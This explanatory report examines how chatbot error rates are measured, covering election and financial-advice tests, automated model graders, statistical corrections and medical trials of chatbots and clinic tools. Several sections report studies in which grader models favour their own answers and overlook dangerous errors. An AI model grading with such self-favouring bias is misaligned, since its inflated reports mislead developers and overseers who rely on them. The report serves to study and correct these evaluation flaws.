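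Journalists are well placed to grade these answers because they know the stories and can recognize a misquotation of their own work. They also have an interest in the outcome, because AI assistants use broadcasters' reporting and compete for their audiences. The alliance is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity (EBU, 2025). This doesn't show that the grades are unfair, but journalists are likely to be strictest about how an assistant credits its sources, which is another reason to treat the 20% for accuracy separately from the 45%.

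### Answers that change from one day to the next

All of these tests could miss a chatbot that answers correctly one day and wrongly another. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed a benchmark to find such cases. Its staff put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on the first 22 questions, which range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

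Fact checkers and data scientists graded the answers by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation. They also wrote a benchmark answer for each question and published these answers with the results.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive topics. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one rule where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

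Asking the 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot. As with other repeated runs, these answers provide little evidence about how it would answer other questions, but they show how much a test result could depend on the day. Suppose a chatbot gives the right registration deadline on five days out of seven. A researcher who asks once will record a success or a failure, and readers won't know that the answer varies from day to day.

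Answers can change from day to day because chatbots generate text partly at random, developers update them, and web searches return different pages. Sometimes the facts have also changed, so a different answer is correct. To separate chance from the other causes, researchers could ask each question several times on the same day. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, chance alone could explain the changes.

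A team at MIT tracked models on a far larger scale during the 2024 presidential campaign. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the team put 12,000 questions to about a dozen models almost every day. The traits that the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Such questions often have no correct answer, so the 16 million responses can show how models change but don't produce an error rate. Full Fact could grade the answers to its 22 questions because a person can check them, but the need for that checking also kept the list short.

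### The study behind the 57% figure for financial advice

In September 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn's own team ran the test.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test in which Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, collecting more than 10,000 answers. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Saturn left one retired model out of the headline figure.

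An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. This standard is severe, especially for questions with long answers. Suppose an answer needs ten points, and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

which happens to be the average pass rate in the study. Under a rubric that gives partial credit, such as PRBench's, the same model would score about 92% if all the points had equal weight.

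The breakdown of failures confirms that omissions account for much of the 57%. Two categories, answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline and answers that were incomplete in some other way, make up 55.5% of the failures. Multiplying each share by 57% gives its share of all answers:

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 55.5% | about 32% |
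| Made-up rule | 6.1% | about 3.5% |
| Outdated regulatory guidance | 2.3% | about 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | about 21% |

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) has a misleading title, since many of the failed answers may have contained nothing false. If Saturn gave each failed answer one label, about a quarter of all answers failed for something other than an omission, which is less than half of the 57% in the title.

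Leaving out a tax charge when advising someone to move a pension could cost them more than a small arithmetic error. A made-up rule in roughly one answer out of 29 is also a serious problem by itself. The Chinese finance portal 金融界 relayed two examples from the *Financial Times* in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension tax rule wrong in a way that could have cost a user £17,500, and a model produced the false claim that people can stop repaying a British student loan by moving abroad.

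Saturn's customers are advisers, so it benefits if people conclude that public chatbots can't replace them. Its strict standard serves that interest, and its choice of questions may too. The models passed only 54% of the time even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation. A human adviser's short answer might well fail the same test, just as the lawyers in the Vals AI study lost points for brevity.

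The comparisons between models are more useful than the 57%, because every model answered the same questions and was graded the same way. Claude Opus 5 passed 61% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 18%. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. With 121 questions, the margin of error for one model is about nine points either way, so the gap between the two Claude models is far too large to be due to chance. On the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, even Opus 5 failed 67% of the time.

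Researchers can also judge financial advice by what would happen to someone who followed it, since an answer could easily fail Saturn's test and still leave the user better off. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a study that did this. It found that following the AI's advice would have left people with more savings overall, although the researchers thought its suggestions for someone who had lost a job were too harsh.

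### What tests by newsrooms and charities contribute

Rates from these tests can't show whether chatbots are more reliable about voting than about money, because the definitions differ so much:

| Test | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | Most graders call the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated voting information | 13.9% |
| States United, 2026 round | Any checkable claim is wrong | 0% |
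| States United, ChatGPT on races for governor | A declared candidate is missing | 88.9% |
| EBU and BBC | Major accuracy error | 20% |
| EBU and BBC | Any significant issue | 45% |
| Saturn | Any required point is missing or wrong | 57% |

Their main advantage over academic studies is speed. Angwin and colleagues published about a month after their test, and Innovating for the Public Good released its findings eight days before the election, while voters could still use them. Testing the public websites also reveals behavior that testing through an API would miss, such as Google's switch from summaries to links.

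Small samples are often the weakness of these tests. Which?, a British consumer organization, asked five chatbots 15 common questions about personal finance, according to its podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* Google objected that 15 queries were too few to be representative and that it hadn't seen the searches or the answers. The sample is indeed far too small for a reliable error rate, but a small test can still show that a particular failure occurs. Which? found that Google's AI Overviews cited an Instagram reel in reply to a question about Isas, the tax-free savings accounts, which shows that the system sometimes relies on poor sources.

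Publishing the questions and answers would address Google's second complaint. Angwin and colleagues released all of theirs, with the grades, so anyone can check whether the officials were too harsh. The usual objection to publication, that developers may train their models on the answers, is weaker when the answers go out of date. A model that memorized the 2026 registration deadline would get the question wrong if it repeated that date in 2028.

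## Can a language model do the grading?

Full Fact's staff could check the answers to 22 questions by hand, but grading HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would take a physician hundreds of hours per model. Large benchmarks therefore tend to use another language model as an automated grader. A model that gets medical questions wrong might also get the grades wrong. In some tests, automated graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but two of them can give the same answers very different scores. Automated grades are useful mainly when experts also grade a sample, which lets researchers estimate how far off the grader is.

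### How an automated grader applies a rubric

To score an answer on HealthBench, software sends the grader the conversation, the answer and one criterion from the physicians' rubric, such as "tells the parent to call an ambulance". The grader marks the criterion as met or not met. The software repeats this for every criterion, about ten per conversation, and adds up the points. The grader doesn't see how many points a criterion is worth and doesn't rate the answer as a whole.

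Other graders work holistically. They have no list of criteria for the question, and either give an answer an overall score or pick the better of two.

A good rubric removes much of the risk of wrong grades. Suppose a model has learned that the maximum daily dose of a drug is 6 grams, when it is really 4. If it graded holistically, it would probably pass an answer that recommends 6 grams. If a criterion says that the answer must give a maximum of 4 grams, the model only has to check whether the answer matches that number. NOHARM's grader had a similarly simple task, because physicians had already rated the possible actions.

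Models are less dependable when they have to find the mistakes themselves. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had two models check medical questions and answers that another model had generated as training data. The checking models found only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations. The sample is tiny, but these results give no reason to trust a model grading without a rubric.

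*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, estimates that an automated grader takes less than a thousandth of the time and money that human graders without specialist training take. Expert graders charge more than those without specialist training.

### How closely automated grades match experts' grades

An early test gave discouraging results. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers without a rubric. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists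 72%.

GPT-4 often missed advice that the experts considered harmful, and it tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. Telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points in each field, which is only one question out of 25.

In the RAND report, Dev and colleagues tested newer language models as graders, using rubrics, on four benchmarks, two of them in specialized biology. They measured the average gap between the automated grade and the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. On 48 answers about engineering bacteria, which three biologists with doctorates had graded, GPT-4.1's average gap was 12.0%. Research assistants with at most introductory college biology had an average gap of 18.7%. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

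GPT-4.1 did better on 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA online, where its average gap was 3.8%, or about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-6 scale. Whether an agent completed an order is probably easier to judge than whether it explained a laboratory technique well.

These are good results for the price, but outperforming research assistants is a weak standard for grading specialist work. In addition, the answers about bacteria came from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a leading model.

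The gap varied widely with the choice of grader and instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap on the bacteria questions was 26.3%, but fell to 15.5% when the model checked one required point at a time. Dev and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the rubrics in more detail, which raised GPT-4.1's gap from 9.8% to 43.6% on a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. They recommend the simplest method, which puts the original rubric, the question and the answer in one request.

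*LiveMedBench*, the test built from online medical cases, seems to suggest the opposite, because its detailed rubrics improved the grading. Yan and colleagues had a small language model turn each physician's advice into criteria and used GPT-4.1 to apply them. Two physicians graded answers to 50 of the cases. The rubric scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a holistic grader, which tended to score too high and missed safety problems.

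With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The rubric grader also scored lower than the physicians on individual criteria. Its macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for the physicians against each other.

The two results are compatible because the ordinary rubric for the bacteria questions already listed what experts wanted to see in each answer, while the holistic grader in *LiveMedBench* had no such list. Graders seem to benefit from expert knowledge about the particular question, which longer instructions written by a model don't supply.

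### The same answers with different graders

HealthBench provides the clearest evidence that a grader can agree well with physicians and still produce a misleading score. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues replaced its standard grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. They first checked Gemma against 29,511 judgments that physicians had labeled. Gemma's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against each other, so by this standard Gemma was as good as a physician.

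The team then graded answers from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model for which OpenAI has published scores:

| Grader | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma's score for the model was about 7 points higher than OpenAI's on the full test and nearly 12 points higher on the hard questions. OpenAI generated its own set of answers, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not much, because even OpenAI's run with the most reasoning scored only 57.6% on the full test. Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, and their scores still differed by 9 points on the full test and 16 on the hard questions.

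The check against physicians did not reveal this because it covered only 34 general criteria, on which physicians had agreed. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those criteria and more lenient on the ones written for individual conversations, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't make the two graders' scores comparable. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compare models only when the same grader has scored them, and readers of leaderboards should do the same.

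Graders can agree on which answers are worse but disagree about how bad they are. In the *No-Harm-Jury* study, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models rate the harm in medical answers from 0 to 1. The strictest model gave an average score of 0.158 and the most lenient 0.072, yet their scores were more closely correlated than those of any other pair. Either model could help rank answers, but applying the same harm cutoff to both models' scores would produce quite different error rates.

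A more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader either. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested graders on 576 pairs of medical answers for which all the clinicians gave the same verdict. Gemma agreed with the clinicians on 76.4% of the pairs, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 65.5%.

### Bias towards a grader's own answers

A model that has learned the wrong dose may approve its own mistake when it grades its own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) looked for such favouritism using 620 questions that American physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which.

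A model might rank its own answer first simply because the answer is the best. To allow for this, the researchers compared how different graders ranked the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other models did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 0.09 places, so hiding the names doesn't remove it. The models may favour their own answers because the style is familiar or because the answers express beliefs they share, but the rankings are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

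Rubrics don't remove graders' bias toward their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) started with criteria that a computer can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of graders did.

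HealthBench has no physicians' verdicts on these answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the standard. Their HealthBench results therefore show which graders differ from other models, and a physician might sometimes have agreed with the grader that differed. The bias also varied a lot. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to wrongly pass its own answers than other models' answers. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most affected, which is worrying because missing an emergency is one of the worst mistakes a medical chatbot can make.

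It is sensible to use graders from several companies and take the majority verdict. Pombal and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. It would still improve on common practice, since Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found that OpenAI's models were the most common graders in medical benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks also test OpenAI's own models.

### Bias towards length

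Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. That is clearly a fault in the grader. A bias toward long answers is harder to identify when the grader uses a rubric, because a longer answer may deserve its extra points.

OpenAI's software for HealthBench includes an adjustment for length. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied it to Apertus-70B, an open model that they had trained further on medical material. The training raised its score from 39.4% to 49.3%, but its answers also grew from about 3,250 to 5,060 characters. At the new length, the deduction is

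(5,060 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47 ≈ 9 points

which leaves 40.3%. The original model's adjusted score is 35.7%, so a gain of 10 points becomes one of less than 5. For another of their models, the adjustment turned a lead of 1.4 points over Google's MedGemma into a deficit of 2.2.

A score adjusted for length is not always fairer. If the extra text includes a warning that a patient needs, the deduction penalizes good advice. Reporting both scores shows how much of an improvement could be due to length.

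### What agreement with experts can't show

A grader's agreement with experts is averaged over all answers, so missing rare, severe errors barely lowers it. Suppose physicians find that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that ten of those are dangerous. An automated grader flags the 90 less serious mistakes, misses all ten dangerous ones and passes every correct answer. It agrees with the physicians on 99% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.94. This grader would pass almost any validation study, although it can't detect the errors that matter most.

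Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with each other can also be a low standard. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma choose the safer of two answers. Its kappa with clinicians was 0.311, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.306. Gemma was as good as a clinician by this measure, but only because the clinicians often disagreed about safety.

If some physicians grade strictly and others leniently, their differences partly cancel out across a large panel. But an automated grader that is slightly too lenient errs in the same direction throughout, so grading more answers makes the measured error rate more precise without correcting it.

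Finally, errors that all the graders share remain hidden. If a model's answer follows an outdated guideline that the automated grader and the physicians also learned, the graders will approve it. Adding more language models to the panel may not help, because their training data overlap. Researchers can look for such errors by checking a sample of approved answers against current guidelines.

### Correcting an error rate for the grader's mistakes

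If researchers know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct the error rate it reports. They need its sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of good answers it passes). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded.

Suppose a grader flags 20% of all answers, catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes 90% of the good ones. The flagged answers are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. If θ is the true error rate, then

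0.20 = 0.80 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general solution in the same way:

θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 143 are wrong, and the grader flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 good answers, which makes 200 flags in total. The grader passes 90% of good answers, but there are so many more good answers than bad ones that about 43% of the flags are false alarms.

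Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a language model. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). The researchers used these two rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates were the same across all of those pairs.

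The correction works badly with a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so changing the share flagged by one percentage point moves the estimate by five.

The formula also works badly when errors are rare. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and the grader's specificity is 91%, but the researchers believe the specificity is 90%. The grader flags about 9.7% of answers, and the formula gives an estimated error rate of −0.4%.

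Even in the example with an error rate of 14%, the correction needs a large calibration set. If experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers, only about 29 will be wrong, so the estimate of the grader's sensitivity is rough. With 5,000 automated grades, the corrected error rate has a margin of about ±6.5 points, compared with ±4.9 points from the experts' 200 grades alone. The corrected rate has the wider margin because the correction uses the experts' grades only to assess the grader and ignores the error rate the experts found.

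The main advantage of calibrating the grader is that researchers can reuse the calibration for other models without paying experts again. This assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model's answers, which the evidence on favouritism makes doubtful. For example, if the grader catches only 60% of the errors in answers from its own family of models, the formula will estimate an error rate of about 10% for a model in that family whose true rate is 14%. Calibrating the grader separately for each model would avoid this but give up most of the savings.

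### Combining a few expert grades with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the experts' grades. Experts grade a random sample, the automated grader grades everything, and the difference between the two on the sample shows how to adjust the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++, which in words is

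estimated rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose experts find errors in 15% of a sample of 200 answers. The automated grader flags 22% of that sample but only 20% of all 5,000 answers. The sample therefore probably contains slightly more bad answers than usual, and the experts' 15% is a little too high. With λ set to 0.5, the estimate is

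15% + 0.5 × (20% − 22%) = 14%

The number λ determines how much the automated grades count, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the experts' result almost unchanged. A lenient grader doesn't bias the estimate, because its leniency affects both of its rates and cancels out.

For the grader in the earlier example, the approximate 95% margins are:

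| Method, with 200 expert grades | Margin |
|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | ±4.9 points |
| Correction formula, with 5,000 automated grades | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++, with 5,000 automated grades | ±3.9 points |

Without the automated grades, experts would have to grade about 310 answers to match PPI++. At $100 per answer, the cost assumed earlier for three lawyers, the automated grades save about $11,000. This is useful, but far less than the thousandfold saving from using an automated grader alone. A more accurate automated grader would save more. The method also treats the experts' grades as the truth, so it can't correct mistakes that the automated grader shares with the experts.

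### Choosing which answers experts should grade

Researchers can make better use of experts' time by carefully choosing which answers the experts grade. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when the goal is to measure how well an automated grader agrees with people. Several other language models first grade all the answers, which costs little. Software then draws 20 random subsets, each the size that the experts can grade. For each subset, it calculates how closely the automated grader agrees with the other models, and it picks the subset where this agreement is closest to their agreement on the full set. The experts grade only that subset.

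The idea is that a subset with typical agreement between models will probably also have typical agreement between the grader and people. Unell and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, with people grading between 5 and 50 answers. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human grades for the same accuracy. In their medical example, it needed 25 grades instead of 50, which saves $1,041.67 if each grade takes five minutes and grading costs $500 an hour.

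The benefit is much less certain in any single study. The method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and at 50 grades the rate was barely above 50%. The method could also fail if all the models share a misconception, because their agreement with each other would then poorly predict their agreement with experts.

Metric Match doesn't estimate how often the answers are wrong, and Unell and colleagues warn against confusing a grader's reliability with accuracy. To estimate an error rate, researchers can have experts grade a larger share of the flagged answers and reweight the results, as with hard questions. In the example with 5,000 answers, the grader flags 1,000 and passes 4,000. If experts read 100 from each group, the margin is about ±3.5 points, slightly better than PPI++ with a random sample. They would also see about 60 wrong answers instead of 29, which helps a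 developer understand what goes wrong.

Experts still need to read answers that the grader passed, because any dangerous errors it missed will be among them. If they read 100 of these and find nothing dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%, so up to 120 of the 4,000 could be dangerous. A limit of one in 1,000 would still take about 3,000 expert grades, so automated grading does little to reduce the expert grading needed to show that severe errors are rare.

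## Does a measured error rate predict what happens when people use the model?

A measured error rate describes how a model answers the questions in a test, however carefully experts or software grade the answers. How often people who use the model end up with a wrong belief or a bad plan is a separate error rate. Harm is a third quantity, which depends on what people do next and how much the mistake matters.

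A model's measured error rate can be higher or lower than the rate at which its users end up making mistakes. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot and then checks the state's website avoids the mistake. A patient who doesn't mention that she takes insulin may get advice that would suit someone else but not her. Another patient may read correct advice to go to hospital and stay at home anyway. Outcomes therefore depend on what people leave out, ignore and check, as well as on the model's accuracy. Most of the research on this comes from medicine.

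### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the first two quantities on the same cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

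Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

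The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models did alone. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' responses named one, then about 47% of the responses from people without a chatbot did.

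On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario and mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Participants had trouble telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, and a longer list is more likely to include one.

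The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

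### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether tests without participants would have predicted these results. They used 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

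The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for people when choosing an action, and unrelated when naming a condition.

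This is good evidence against relying on simulated users, at least of the kind available in 2024. The trial's results for the chatbots themselves need more caution, because the models are old and the participants weren't ill. Someone with a terrifying headache might describe it more fully, or less clearly, than a participant who was paid £2.25 to read about one.

In their public summary, Bean, Payne and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but the groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do. The models' own advice was also poor. Given every detail, they chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so testing them without people would have revealed much of that problem.

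### What patients leave out

Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which facts matter. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that most tests skip this questioning because someone has already turned the patient's complaint into a clear clinical problem. They wrote four scripts that each begin with a vague message. In one, the patient mentions vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later reveals skipping an insulin shot, which points to a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

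They ran the scripts on recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Telling the models to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Four scripts are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how a model could pass a test that mentions the patient's insulin at the start and still fail a patient who doesn't mention it.

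A much larger study suggests that an AI recovers some of the missing information when it asks better questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to talk to one of five versions of an AI system. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information. Doctors checked the AI's diagnoses for 517 people who had reported what a clinician told them.

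The versions that asked users for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users direct the conversation. They listed the reported diagnosis among their top five in roughly 72% to 78% of cases. Doctors who read the same conversations did significantly worse than the AI, although they couldn't ask questions. Only 9% of participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the study didn't test how users interpreted the AI's list, which is the step where most of the correct answers were lost in the Oxford trial.

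### What physicians ignore

Physicians should be better than the public at recognizing a good suggestion. Wu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with 101 American generalists, using the 100 NOHARM cases. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- search engines and medical references, but no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource they liked, including AI products for doctors

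The software that graded the AI systems also graded the 606 plans against the same expert ratings. The main score was a version of F1 that penalized missing and inappropriate steps and counted a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one.

Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below leading models working alone. Some physicians with access to the AI didn't use it. The gap between those who used it and those who didn't was wider than the gap between conditions, but this comparison is weaker because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have differed in skill or had different cases. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with a higher score.

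GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the physicians then left out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone. The physicians and the model evidently missed different things, so neither one's error rate predicts how well they could do together.

Some of the omissions may be less serious than the scores imply. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician might provide without writing them down. The ratings also didn't account for cost, so a plan that included every useful test could score well even if it would burden a real clinic.

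### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI during real visits. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes in the background. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. This design avoids some of the problems in the Oxford trial because the clinician doesn't have to think of a question.

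*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians got it within each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits involved AI, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They rated history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

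Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, which is 5.5 errors per 100 visits. If that is a 16% reduction, the error rate without the tool was

5.5% / 0.16 ≈ 35%

and the rate with it was about 29%. The same calculation for treatment gives a fall from about 55% to 48%. These are useful improvements, but they left most of the errors in place.

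In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as those who couldn't. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The alerts had a larger effect afterwards.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Using GPT-4.1 to grade the visits instead gave larger reductions in errors than the physicians' ratings did, 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment.

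### Better notes without better outcomes

A later trial at Penda made patients' health the main measure. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomized trials to test generative AI in this way. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

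Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured AI. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, including one with 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

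Expert reviewers again preferred the notes from the AI group. The odds that they considered a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for that group, and the result for treatment plans was similar. In 1,000 cases with a red alert, experts judged 92% of the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%.

Most primary care patients recover regardless of how good their notes are, so even real improvements in care may barely affect a two-week failure rate. Rare successes are also hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed, and that a specialist confirmed it. A few such cases could matter enormously to the families but barely change the average.

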